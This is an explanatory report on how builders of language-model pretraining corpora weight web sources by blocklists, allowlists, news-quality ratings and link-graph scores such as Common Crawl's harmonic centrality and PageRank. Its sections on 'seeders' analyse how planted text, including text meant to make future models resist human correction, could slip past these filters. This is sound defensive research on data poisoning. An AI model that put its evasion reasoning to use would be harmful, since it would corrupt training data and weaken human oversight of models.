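# Domain reputation and link-graph signals for weighting web sources in pretraining corpora

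## Where a source's reputation enters the making of a training corpus

A large language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that comes mostly from the web. *Common Corpus* (2025), which introduces an open training dataset, reports that recent models such as DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody can read that much, so builders write automatic rules to decide which pages go in. Many of these rules concern the text, such as its length, its language and how much of it repeats, while others concern the source. A page may get in or stay out because its site is on a list, other sites link to it, it draws many visitors, Wikipedia cites it, or forum readers voted for it. Domain reputation is a source-based judgement about a whole site. Link-graph signals are scores that builders compute from the network of links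 between sites.

Much of the web text in these corpora comes from Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives its archive away. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 of them, or 64%, had trained on some filtered version of the archive. The true share may well have been higher, since the builders of some models disclosed nothing about their data. Two newer papers make broader claims without giving a count. *Common Corpus* describes the processing of large web datasets, with Common Crawl as the original example, as a pipeline that nearly all language models share, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calls the archive foundational for training most models.

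### URL, host and registered domain

Suppose someone keeps a baking blog and publishes a page at the URL blog.example.com/rye-bread. The part before the slash, blog.example.com, is the host, which is the full name of a web server. The registered domain is example.com, which the owner registered and pays for. The owner can add shop.example.com, or a thousand more hosts, without registering anything else. A builder who scores each host separately is therefore counting units that an owner can add at almost no cost.

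Common Crawl groups hosts into registered domains using the public suffix list, a shared catalogue of endings such as co.uk, as its *cc webgraph statistics* explains. The list is needed because a registered domain can have more than two parts, as example.co.uk does. Common Crawl's figures show more hosts per domain in its link graph than in its crawl archive. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, which belong to 33.1 million registered domains. The link graph is much larger because it can include a host that has only received a link from a crawled page. In *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs*, Vaughan (2026) reports 288.6 million hosts and 134.2 million domains in that month's graph, or more than two hosts per domain.

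### From crawl to training run

The rye-bread page can reach a model only if a crawler fetches it. According to Baack, Common Crawl's database held about 25 billion known URLs in August 2023, and each monthly crawl in those years fetched three to five billion. To choose among them, Common Crawl relies on harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when fewer links separate a domain from the rest of the web. The crawler is more likely to visit a domain with a high score, and it also takes more URLs from that domain. URLs that it has never fetched, or has not fetched for some time, get extra points. The crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026).

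A good deal of selection by reputation, in the sense of link position, has thus already happened before any builder downloads a file. If few sites link to example.com, the crawler may never fetch the rye-bread page, and the page will then be missing from every later count of what builders discarded. Well-regarded sites can also be missing because they block the crawler. The New York Times and Facebook both use robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, to keep Common Crawl away from most or all of their pages.

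For the later steps, *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually complete figures. Its builders began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, covering 2013 to 2024. Software first extracted the running text from each page's HTML, a step in which the source's identity plays no part. The choice of extraction tool does affect the finished model. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) replaced the text that Common Crawl extracts itself and gained more than three points on an average over 22 tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect answers.

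Reputation does play a part in the next step. The Olmo 3 pipeline dropped every page whose URL matched its blocklists of banned words and spam or adult sites. This hard filter removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the pool, while rules about length alone removed 103.4 billion. *FLUX* (2026) describes another recent pipeline, in which one stage looks up the page's registered domain in a public blocklist and three more search the URL for bad words. In a sample from a 2025 crawl, the three word searches together removed less than 0.1% of all tokens. Hard filters on the source are common, but the measured share of text they remove in these two pipelines is small.

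After the remaining text rules, Olmo 3 had 38.7 billion documents, and removing duplicates cut them to 9.7 billion. This step was nearly neutral between sources, since Olmo 3 kept an arbitrary copy among identical documents and the most recently crawled copy among near-identical ones. If another site had copied the rye-bread recipe under a new header, the recipe would survive, but possibly under the copier's address, which would matter to anyone judging sources afterwards. *K2-V2* (2025) favored curated collections, keeping their copy of a document when it matched one from Common Crawl.

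The remaining pages go to a quality classifier, a model that scores a page from its text alone. The classifier has no information about the publisher, but judgements about sources can enter through its training, because someone has to choose the examples of good text. One older choice was OpenWebText2, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. A classifier trained on those pages gives higher scores to text that resembles them, including text from sites nobody voted for. Li and colleagues compared several sets of examples and in each case kept the top-scoring tenth of pages. The resulting language model scored 35.7 on the 22-task average when the examples came from Wikipedia and 34.7 when they came from OpenWebText2. The best result, 41.0, came from a mixture of two less prestigious sources: a dataset of instructions with answers, and popular posts from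 the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The Olmo 3 builders used the same two sources and added records of chatbot conversations.

The last step is sampling, which determines how many times the model sees each surviving page. The Olmo 3 developers sorted their web pages into 24 topics, such as "Food and Dining", and split each topic into 20 bands by quality score. To set each topic's share, they trained many very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best. Within each topic, the quality score determined how often a page appeared. In the report's plotted example, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times each. Of the 252.6 billion starting documents, 3.15 billion, or about one in eighty, contributed to the final mix.

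A builder could also apply a source weight at this last step, making pages from chosen sites more or less likely to enter the corpus, but Olmo 3 weighted web pages only by topic and text quality. It also weighted whole collections. Judging by its token counts, the training run used FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages, about four and a half times over, but only about two thirds of the available text from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, so Wikipedia's reputation evidently did not lead to its text being repeated.

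### Filters and weights

A toy corpus can illustrate the difference between a hard filter and a source weight. The pool has 1,000 pages, 100 of them from one site, and the training run makes 500 draws, which may include the same page more than once. The expected number of draws from the site is *T* × *wn* / (*wn* + *m*), where *T* is the total number of draws, *w* is the site's weight, *n* is the number of pages from the site and *m* is the number from all other sites.

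| Treatment of the site | Expected draws from it, out of 500 | Average times each of its pages appears |
|---|---|---|
| None (*w* = 1) | 50 | 0.5 |
| Blocklist (*w* = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of one half | 26 | 0.26 |
| Weight of 3 | 125 | 1.25 |

Blocklisting a site is the same as giving it a weight of zero, but filters and graded weights fail differently in practice. When a filter misjudges a good site, the corpus loses the whole site, while a weight of one half loses roughly half of it. With a filter threshold, a site just below it contributes nothing and a site just above it contributes as much as the best site, so someone trying to get bad text in needs to pass the threshold only once. Under a graded weight, every improvement in the site's score increases its exposure a little, and a weight above 1 also repeats whatever the site contains, including planted text.

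### Four things "reputation" can mean

Popularity is how many people visit a site. Link position is where the site stands in the network of links. Factual reliability is how far one can trust the site's statements, and usefulness for training is how much a model improves by learning from its text. Corpus builders want usefulness for training, but measuring it site by site takes a lot of resources, so they tend to use something easier to count.

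A source can score high on one of the four and low on another. A host that serves web fonts can have an excellent link position, because Common Crawl counts links to fonts, scripts and images along with ordinary ones, but it may hold no text worth training on. A celebrity gossip site can draw millions of readers while publishing rumours. A small harbour's tide tables are accurate but would teach a language model almost nothing. The contributors to Explain Like I'm Five are mostly amateurs and no editor checks their facts, but their posts went into the best set of examples that Li and colleagues tested.

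Robots.txt rules and rate limits affect how many of a site's pages are in the archive. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, therefore warns users of its copy of the April 2026 crawl against treating the page count as a sign of a site's popularity.

### The seeder

This work is more than routine cleanup because of seeders, people or groups that publish web text to influence models later trained on it. Their motive may be commercial, as when a firm wants chatbots to recommend its product, or political, as when a government wants its account of a dispute to be accepted as common knowledge. Seeders may also want to influence how AI systems behave. They could publish stories and essays in which such systems accept or resist human correction, hoping that later models will do the same.

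Marketers who once worked only on search rankings now openly study the scores that Common Crawl publishes. A post by Common Crawl (2026) features one of them, the consultant Metehan Yesilyurt, who wanted to know whether training data could explain why certain domains get recommended so often. Common Crawl has told businesses that a presence in training data is becoming as important as search rankings once were, and it offers them a free guide to staying visible in its crawl. Most of this is ordinary publicity and need not involve deceit, but some of the advice promises too much. LLMrefs' *Common Crawl harmonic centrality is the new metric for AI optimization* presents the link score as a measure of a site's weighting in training datasets. The score influences what Common Crawl fetches, but whether it influences anything after that depends on the corpus builder. In Olmo 3, the odds for web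 pages were based on other signals.

A seeder controls the text, page count, host names and outbound links of their own sites. They can also buy links on other people's sites and use accounts to post text on forums, wikis and code repositories, where it appears under a domain whose reputation other people built. They do not control whether strangers link to them, what moderators delete, which sites blocklist maintainers add, or where a corpus builder sets a threshold. Open publication reduces the uncertainty about that threshold. The Olmo 3 builders released their topic and quality classifiers, so anyone can score a draft before posting it.

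Two questions therefore apply to every signal of source reputation, and evidence that answers one does not answer the other. The first is whether the signal finds useful text. Li and colleagues show how to test this by holding the model, the training recipe and the amount of training fixed, changing only the data, and comparing scores on the same tasks. The second is whether the signal resists an adversary who knows it is in use. The natural measure is how much money, time or risk of exposure it would take for a seeder to make a manufactured site, one that exists to carry planted text or links, look as good as an honest one.

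The filter that produces the best model may not be the hardest to fake. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a text classifier beat every other filter they tried, but someone who plants pages for a corpus to collect controls every word that such a classifier scores. A link score should be harder to fake because it depends partly on what other people do. But when the same researchers kept only the fifth of pages with the highest PageRank, a well-known link score, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained without that selection.

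## Blocklists, allowlists and expert ratings of websites

The simplest way to judge a source is to look it up in an existing list. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) names only two signals in production pipelines that come from outside a page's own text: blocklists of domains and collections of links shared on social networks. Blocklists are cheap enough to run on every document. In the cost breakdown in *Olmo 3*, checking the addresses of 252.6 billion documents took 1.68% of the time in a stage that cost about $11,300, so the check cost roughly $190.

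### Matching an address against a list

Suppose a blocklist contains example.com and the crawl holds the rye-bread page at blog.example.com. Whether the page survives depends on the matching rule. Nutch, an open-source crawler from Apache, has a filter that offers both of the usual ones. A host rule applies only if the entire host name is the same, so an entry for example.com would leave the blog alone. A domain rule applies to every host whose name ends in the listed domain, so the same entry would remove the blog, the shop and any host the owner adds next year. (The comparison has to go by whole segments between the dots, or notexample.com would match too.)

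A seeder who owns a domain can create new hosts under it for free, so exact host matching is nearly useless against them. Matching the whole domain catches the new hosts, but on a blogging platform a single entry can remove thousands of unrelated writers.

A third method checks URLs against lists of words instead of a list of sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes a web corpus of five trillion tokens that was filtered by searching each URL for strict, hard and soft words. A single strict word was enough to ban the page, even inside a longer string or broken up by dots and hyphens, since some sites split words to get past filters. A single hard word also banned the page, but only if it appeared as a whole word. Soft words such as "webcam" and "escort" banned the page only if there were at least two matches. The soft list was meant to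 spare medical and legal pages.

None of this troubles a seeder, who picks the domain name and can call it something like a local newspaper.

### Lists in named corpora

For the lookup, Penedo and colleagues used UT1, a set of blocklists from the University of Toulouse. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which also uses UT1, says its usual users are schools. People and robots contribute entries, and the maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week. There are few alternatives. After the once popular Shalla list closed, a developer of the IPFire firewall wrote that the project had only the Toulouse list left.

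RefinedWeb's version of the blocklist had about 4.6 million entries in ten categories. Adult sites accounted for 4,516,478 entries (99%), and phishing and malware sites for 42,445. The other eight categories, including dating, gambling, file hosting and online chat, together had 7,380. The builders tried the list on 832 million pages, and 6.04 million (0.73%) matched.

That trial also turned up false positives. Fewer than 100 of the 4.6 million domains were on the list by mistake, but they included blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites with thousands of pages each, and they accounted for a significant portion of the pages removed. The builders found them by manually inspecting every domain that had matched more than 4,000 pages; the highest count was 79,000. This check would have missed a wrongly listed site with 3,000 pages. The number of bad entries is therefore a poor measure of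 how much legitimate text is lost, and a builder who adopts a public list without inspecting its largest matches may lose a good deal of it.

Later corpora reused much of this work. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced a large English corpus from Hugging Face and presented URL filtering as a way to reduce adult and toxic content. *GneissWeb* (2025) started from FineWeb's output and so inherited its exclusions. *FineWeb2* (2025) extended the pipeline to other languages, but its builders applied the adult-content blocklist before separating the languages, so the same list applies to all of them. Olmo 3 took its banned words from the lists of RefinedWeb and FineWeb, and its 0.9% removal rate is close to the 0.73% in RefinedWeb's trial. A mistake in one list can therefore affect several corpora whose builders did not make the original judgement.

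Propaganda is largely outside the scope of these lists. The nearest of RefinedWeb's ten categories covers "hate, racism, etc" and had 390 entries. None of the ten covers false news or sites that exist to carry machine-written text. UT1 now offers a "fakenews" category, according to a blocklist index kept by the router software project OpenWrt, but it is not among RefinedWeb's ten. A pro-Kremlin operation such as the Pravda network could publish for years without qualifying as an adult, phishing or gambling site.

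Larger collections of labels have the same gap. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects 662,575 domains labelled as credible or not, to train models that predict credibility partly from links. The phishing datasets supplied 649,825 labels and the misinformation datasets only 4,818. Phishing is easier to label in bulk because a page that imitates a bank's login screen is fraudulent regardless of the views it expresses, while somebody has to read a site to call it propaganda and then defend that judgement.

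Existing misinformation lists are small and go out of date without maintenance. *Mutual Hyperlinking Among Misinformation Peddlers* (2021) drew on four public lists with 1,707 domains in total. The researchers ranked 1,389 domains from these lists to push down mislabelled ones such as imdb.com, the film database, and 1,059 remained after cleaning. In *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024) checked which listed sites were still live. More than half the sites on unmaintained lists from 2017 to 2019 were dead. Of 55 sites on a BuzzFeed list, 35% were still live, compared with 96% of the 3,227 rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, which keeps its ratings up to date.

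Some of the dead sites had only changed their domain names. The founders of YourNewsWire, a site that many fact-checkers had identified as a source of misinformation, moved it from yournewswire.com to newspunch.com in 2019. A blocklist that listed only the old domain would have let through every page on the new one.

### Allowlists and curated domains

An allowlist excludes every site that nobody has approved. Corpus builders have usually chosen the approved sources by hand and by type, such as an encyclopedia, an archive of scientific papers, court opinions, patents, or a forum for programmers. Each source needs its own processing and yields a limited amount of text. Penedo and colleagues put The Pile, a well-known corpus of this kind, at about 340 billion tokens, of which only 18% came from general web pages. Training sets for recent large models start at 14 trillion tokens, about 40 times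 as much. Builders have stretched curated sources by repeating them, most often between one and five times.

Blocklists for web corpora often include domains that are available as curated datasets. RefinedWeb excludes 12 well-known sources, including Wikipedia, arXiv, GitHub and Reddit, so that others can add cleaned copies without creating duplicates. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, reports dropping web pages from philpapers.org and theses.fr because the corpus already included those collections. It also reports separately dropping pages that UT1 listed as harmful. A corpus's list of excluded domains can therefore contain both high-quality and harmful sites.

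The removal also allowed a partial test of whether prestigious sources are necessary. Penedo and colleagues trained models on RefinedWeb alone, without those 12 sources, and compared them with models trained on The Pile. With the same amount of compute, the RefinedWeb models did better on a set of standard language tasks. The two corpora also differed in text extraction, filtering and deduplication, so the result does not isolate the effect of the source list. It is still evidence against the older belief that a good model needs hand-picked sources, at least for general language ability. The tasks did not measure whether a model repeats false claims.

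### Expert ratings of news sites

Ratings can separate sites more finely than lists can. The company NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, and treats those scoring below 60 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check uses a 10-point scale on which higher numbers are worse, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. If raters disagreed widely, a corpus builder who relied on one of them would be adopting that organization's opinions.

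In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 domains. NewsGuard rated 8,178 domains, Media Bias/Fact Check 3,216 and a panel of professional fact-checkers only 60. For each pair of sets, the researchers calculated the correlation between the scores of the sites that both had rated. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86.

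The researchers then merged the ratings into one score. Several organizations rate more than one quality, so there were 16 scales, with many ratings missing. The researchers estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scales that captures the most variation. The merged score is the first such combination, which accounted for 68.21% of the variation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Reuters gets 1.00 and Natural News 0.00. The published version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because the company required it, though including them changes little.

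| Site | Merged score | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Iffy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Tribune | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1 |
| New York Times | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Common Dreams | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Breitbart | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0 |
| whatdoesitmean | 0.15 | 0.11 | not rated | 0.00 | 1 |

The raters broadly agree on the order of sites, so the merged score is useful for research, but it is less suitable for a hard filter. One rater gives Common Dreams 0.75 and another gives it 0.03, so whether a filter kept the site would depend on whose ratings the builder bought. A cut-off of 0.60 would exclude 80% of the domains rated by the fact-checkers but only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, partly because the fact-checkers had rated mostly poor sites. Some of the agreement is also based on few cases, as NewsGuard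 and the fact-checkers have only 44 sites in common.

The last column shows an important problem with using a blocklist to score sites for a corpus. The Iffy index lists only unreliable sites, 1,388 of them, so Lin and colleagues gave those a 0 and every other domain a 1. The site whatdoesitmean, which the fact-checkers had rated lowest, was missing from the index and so received a 1.

The published recipes of RefinedWeb, FineWeb and Olmo 3 don't mention weighting by such ratings, and low coverage alone would make it difficult. Kondrup and colleagues count between 45 and 51 million domains in each of three monthly graphs from late 2024, so the 11,520 rated domains are about one in 4,000. Their share of the text must be larger, since news sites publish a lot, but anyone building a corpus with the ratings would still need a rule for nearly every domain. The ratings also apply to whole sites,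 although low-quality sites often reprint accurate stories from the Associated Press, as Lin and colleagues point out.

### The default for an unlisted domain

How such a system treats unlisted domains is its most important setting, and it is easy to overlook. Apache publishes two Nutch filters with opposite defaults. The filter with host and domain rules accepts a URL that matches no rule, while the pattern-based filter excludes it unless the operator adds a final pattern that accepts the rest of the web. The blocklists in RefinedWeb, FineWeb and Olmo 3 all let unlisted domains through.

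In a hypothetical web of one million honest domains, 10,000 are on an allowlist. A seeder registers 50 new domains a week for a year, 2,600 in all, and fills each with as much text as an honest site. Volunteers find every one of them and add it to a blocklist eight weeks after it appears. At the end of the year, a builder collects the pages and applies one of the following rules.

| Rule | Seeded domains admitted | Honest domains admitted |
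|---|---|---|
| Admit unless listed, with today's blocklist | 400 | 1,000,000 |
| Admit unless listed, with a copy six months old | 1,700 | 1,000,000 |
| Admit unless listed, with no category for such sites | 2,600 | 1,000,000 |
| Exclude unless listed | 0 | 10,000 |

The 400 in the first row is the registration rate of 50 names a week times the delay of 8 weeks. Publishing the blocklist more often barely changes it, because a new name can't be listed until somebody finds it. If the volunteers halve their delay, the seeder can get back to 400 by registering 100 names a week, which costs an extra $500 a week at an assumed price of $10 a name. The third row is the closest to current practice for propaganda, since the volunteers who maintain a list of adult sites are not looking for propaganda.

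A builder can improve the result in the first row just by downloading the blocklist later. A list downloaded eight weeks after the last crawl would contain all 2,600 names, and since training corpora often use crawls that are months or years old, builders can usually apply a list newer than the pages. Because the pages can be so old, builders should also keep dead domains on the list. Olmo 3 includes pages from as far back as 2013, when many of those sites were live. This defence still depends on somebody looking for the seeder's sites.

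A site's age can be used to set a default between the two. OpenText, which sells website reputation scores, counts newness heavily against a site because most new sites are junk, and it often has to explain the low scores to customers. OpenWrt's index also includes lists of domains registered in the past 7 to 35 days. In the example, holding back every domain for its first 12 weeks would give the volunteers time to catch all the seeded names. But if the 12 weeks start at registration, the seeder can buy names early, leave them empty and publish in week 13. Starting the wait when a crawler first sees text on the site would at least force the seeder to show that text to anyone looking.

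For legal reasons, Lucie's builders excluded any site that had no robots.txt file or whose file blocked Common Crawl. This rule may exclude honest hobbyists who have never heard of robots.txt, and a seeder can satisfy it by writing the file in a minute.

Giving unlisted domains a low source weight substantially reduces the share of seeded text only when the approved sites already hold a large part of the text. In the first row, seeded domains supply 0.040% of the text if all domains are the same size. If the builder keeps the allowlisted sites at full weight and cuts every other domain to one tenth, the seeded share falls only to 0.037%, because the cut applies equally to the 990,000 unlisted honest domains and the 400 seeded ones.

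"Exclude unless listed" is the only rule in the table that keeps a seeder from gaining anything by registering more domain names, but it also excludes 99% of the honest domains. Under this rule, the seeder has to place text on a listed site instead. On Reddit and GitHub, which are both among the curated sources that RefinedWeb sets aside for separate use, that takes only an account.

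## How a crawl graph is built and scored

A crawl graph is a network of sites joined by the links between them. It includes every site the crawler has visited or found a link to, so a corpus builder can use it to score nearly any page, whereas a list covers only the sites somebody has added. Common Crawl publishes a new graph each month in two versions, one with hosts as nodes and the other with registered domains. Each node has two scores, harmonic centrality and PageRank.

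### From links to edges

Each graph covers three consecutive monthly crawls. For every crawled page, Common Crawl stores a record of the page's links. Its published code turns these records into directed edges from the page's host to each host the page links to.

Suppose the rye-bread page at blog.example.com links three times to a flour mill's website, once to shop.example.com and once to an older post on the same blog. It also loads a font from another company's server. The blog then has three outgoing edges in the host graph, to the mill, the shop and the font server. The link to the older post produces no edge because it stays on the same host. The three links to the mill produce only one edge because, as Vaughan told a user, the graph doesn't count the links between two hosts. One link from a large newspaper therefore helps a site as much in this graph as links from every page of the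 newspaper.

The edge to the font server counts the same as the edge to the mill. Common Crawl's release notes list other sources of edges that readers wouldn't consider recommendations, including redirects, links in the HTTP headers that a server sends before a page, and sitemap addresses in robots.txt files. Since 2019, Common Crawl has also used the thumbnail addresses that pages supply for social network previews. It leaves out URLs that have an IP address instead of a host name.

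Many sites label links posted by visitors "nofollow" to ask search engines not to treat them as endorsements. Common Crawl describes its graphs as including all types of links and mentions no exception for this label, which suggests that a nofollow link in a blog comment counts as much as an ordinary link in the article.

The graph also doesn't record when a link was found within its three-month window. Baranawal (2021) asked for a version with dates in *Time aware web-graphs*, and Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, replied that the merged graphs don't mark which of the three crawls a node or edge came from. A link that was online for one crawl therefore counts as much as a link that was there for all three. Because the three-month windows overlap, an edge that the crawler saw only in August 2026 appears in the August, September and October releases.

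Until the end of 2025, Common Crawl removed a leading "www." from host names, which made its graphs about 5% smaller. Nagel, in *Host-link extraction*, announced that the graphs would keep the prefix from the first release of 2026, because removing it made it harder to join the graph with other data about hosts. The July 2026 release note still described the old rule, but the October note describes the new one. A lookup that matches pages to graph scores without accounting for this change can miss a host or return the score of a host whose name differs only by the "www."

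### Hosts that nobody has crawled

Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs August, September, and October 2026* (2026) was the newest release it listed in late November. The host graph has 242.8 million nodes and 2.4 billion edges. Most nodes are hosts that the crawler did not visit that autumn. According to *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the last of the three crawls captured pages from only 41.4 million hosts.

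Of the 242.8 million hosts, 178.6 million (73.55%) are dangling nodes, which have no outgoing edges. Some are crawled hosts that returned only error pages or link to no other host. The rest are in the graph only because a crawled page links to them, and Common Crawl may not know whether they exist. For its first in-house graph, it reported that it knew 320 million hosts only from links, and that it had skipped obviously invalid names but had not looked up the others in DNS. A typo in a link can therefore create a node for a website that never existed.

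At the other extreme, 38.6 million hosts, 15.91% of the total, form the largest strongly connected component, a core in which a path of links leads from any host to any other.

The size of the graph changes a good deal from one release to the next, as the figures on Common Crawl's blog show.

| Crawls in the host graph | Hosts (millions) | Edges (billions) | Edges per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2025 | 691.1 | 5.0 | 7 |
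| November 2025 to January 2026 | 279.4 | 13.4 | 48 |
| March to May 2026 | 262.4 | 8.1 | 31 |
| May to July 2026 | 240.4 | 3.7 | 15 |
| August to October 2026 | 242.8 | 2.4 | 10 |

The number of edges fell by more than 80% between January and October 2026, while the number of hosts fell by 13%. The web probably didn't lose most of its links in nine months, and the crawls stayed between 2.0 and 2.3 billion pages a month. Whatever the cause, a host's raw score can change between releases even if the same hosts link to it, so ranks are safer to compare.

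### Merging hosts into registered domains

Common Crawl builds the second version of the graph by merging all hosts that share a registered domain into one node. It identifies the domains with the public suffix list. Volunteers keep editing that list, so the release note gives the exact version. Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026) used a copy from July 6. Merging reduced 240.4 million hosts to 118.0 million domains and 3.7 billion edges to 2.8 billion. The share of dangling nodes fell from 74% to 63%, and the share of nodes in the well-connected core rose from 15% to 25%.

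In the domain graph, blog.example.com and shop.example.com merge into the single node example.com, so the link between them can no longer raise any node's score. A seeder who creates a thousand hosts under one domain has a thousand nodes in the host graph but only one in the domain graph. Merging also treats a domain's hosts as one site even when different people write them, which is a problem on blogging platforms.

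### Harmonic centrality and PageRank

The harmonic centrality of a host *v* is

*H*(*v*) = Σ 1/*d*(*u*,*v*),

where the sum covers every other host *u*, and *d*(*u*,*v*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *u* to *v*. A host one link away adds 1 to the score, a host two links away adds ½, and a host from which no path leads to *v* adds 0. Common Crawl's statistics page prints the distance the other way round, as *d*(*v*,*u*). Read literally, that would reward a host for its own outgoing links, which its owner can add at will. The definition above is the one given by Paolo Boldi and Sebastiano Vigna, the computer scientists whose software Common Crawl uses to process its graphs.

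PageRank describes an imagined surfer. At each step, the surfer follows a random link from the current host with probability α, called the damping factor and usually set to 0.85, or else jumps to a random host. A host's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there:

PR(*v*) = (1 − α)/*n* + α Σ PR(*u*)/*L*(*u*).

Here *n* is the number of hosts, the sum covers the hosts that link to *v*, and *L*(*u*) is the number of outgoing edges from *u*. From a dangling host the surfer always jumps, which adds the same small amount to every host's score. (The formula on Common Crawl's page omits the damping factor.)

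The two scores can rank the same hosts in opposite orders. In a web of five hosts, suppose three bakeries link to a flour mill, the mill links only to a rye-bread blog, and the blog links to no other host. The mill is one link from each bakery, so its harmonic centrality is 3. The blog is one link from the mill and two from each bakery, so its harmonic centrality is 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5.

For PageRank, let *t* be the share each host receives from random jumps. Each bakery has only *t*. The mill has *t* + 0.85 × 3*t* = 3.55*t*, and the blog has *t* + 0.85 × 3.55*t* = 4.0175*t*. The five shares must add up to 1, so *t* is about 0.095. The mill gets 0.336 and the blog 0.380, so PageRank ranks the blog first.

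Three other measures appear often in work on link graphs. A host's in-degree is the number of hosts that link to it. Its betweenness is the sum, over all pairs of other hosts, of the fraction of shortest paths between the two that pass through it. Its Katz centrality counts routes of any length that end at it, and multiplies each route's weight by a constant below 1 for every link in the route.

| Measure | Mill | Blog |
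|---|---|---|
| In-degree | 3 | 1 |
| Betweenness | 3 | 0 |
| Katz, with a constant of ½ | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Harmonic centrality | 3 | 2.5 |
| PageRank, with α = 0.85 | 0.336 | 0.380 |

PageRank favours the blog because the mill's only link goes to it, so the blog receives all the score the mill passes on. If the mill also links back to the three bakeries, the blog receives only a quarter of that score, and its PageRank drops to 0.144. Its harmonic centrality stays at 2.5 because no distance to it has changed. Harmonic centrality therefore gives a link from a directory that lists a million sites the same weight as a link from an equally well-placed site that links to only one.

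Working out every distance in the October graph would mean checking about 59 quadrillion ordered pairs of hosts. Common Crawl instead uses the HyperBall algorithm to estimate how many hosts can reach a given host within one link, within two, and so on, using small counters that estimate the number of different hosts without storing a list of them. Subtracting each count from the next gives the number of hosts at each exact distance, and these are the only counts used in the formula. For the blog, there is one host at distance 1 and three at distance 2. The published scores are therefore estimates, though good ones for ranking.

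Dangling hosts can receive a harmonic score but can't contribute to another host's, since no path leads out of them. Every score in the October graph therefore comes from the other 64.2 million hosts. A seeder who registers new hosts to link to a target gains nothing from them until Common Crawl has crawled them and found the links.

### Boldi and Vigna's axioms

In *Axioms for Centrality*, Boldi and Vigna (2014) proposed three properties that any sensible centrality measure should have and checked the best-known measures against them. Only harmonic centrality satisfied all three.

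The size axiom concerns two separate groups of hosts, one in which every host links to every other and a ring in which each host links only to the next. If either group grows while the other stays the same size, its members should eventually score higher. Harmonic centrality satisfies this. Each host in a fully linked group of five scores 4, while each host in a ring scores 1 + ½ + ⅓ and so on. That sum grows slowly but without limit, and it passes 4 when the ring reaches 32 hosts. In-degree fails because a host in a ring has one incoming link however long the ring is. PageRank also fails because it gives every host in both groups the same score, whatever the size of each group.

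The density axiom concerns a fully linked group of hosts and a ring of the same size, where one host in the group and one in the ring link to each other. It requires the group's connecting host to score higher than the ring's. With five hosts in each, harmonic centrality meets this requirement, with scores of 6.28 and 5.08. Betweenness ranks the ring's connecting host higher because paths around the ring have to pass through it.

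Score monotonicity requires that a new link always raise the score of the host it points to. Harmonic centrality meets this requirement because the new link puts the linking host at distance 1 and moves no other host further away. PageRank also meets it.

The axioms are a good reason to prefer harmonic centrality as a measure of which sites are central, but they don't cover resistance to manipulation. Score monotonicity guarantees that a site's score rises whenever an additional host links to it, whether the site's owner earned the link or bought it.

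### How the score steers the crawler

Harmonic centrality influences both which sites the crawler visits and how many pages it takes from each. New and long-unvisited URLs get extra points, so a long-unvisited page on a moderately linked site can move ahead of a recently fetched page on a better-linked one. In October 2026, 830.1 million of the 2.16 billion captured pages, or 38%, came from URLs that no earlier crawl had visited.

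The limit on pages per site affects a minority of hosts. Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, studied 5.65 million hosts in a crawl from early 2024 and found that the crawler had fetched nearly all the known URLs for most of them. The main obstacle for a small site is getting into the crawl. A manufactured site with a million pages would also need a high score to get most of them fetched.

The score has also affected which URLs Common Crawl finds. Between 2017 and 2019, Common Crawl looked for new URLs with a breadth-first search of links from the home pages of the highest-ranked sites. In February 2017, the search covered pages up to two links from the home pages of the top 5 million hosts. By November 2018, it covered pages up to ten links from the home pages of the top 40 million domains.

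A site with no incoming links may stay out of the crawl entirely. In Neo Genesis Research's *Inclusion check for an AI-native company domain (neogenesis.app)* (2026), a company asked why recent crawls did not include its website. Greg Lindahl answered for Common Crawl that the last three crawls had found no links to it. The company had links on GitHub and Hugging Face, but the crawler doesn't go deeply into either site. Lindahl declined to add the website by hand, saying that Common Crawl preferred the process to be "organic". This rule applies to everyone, but it favours people who already have well-connected friends online. Baack points out that it makes sites related to digitally marginalized communities less likely to appear in the crawl.

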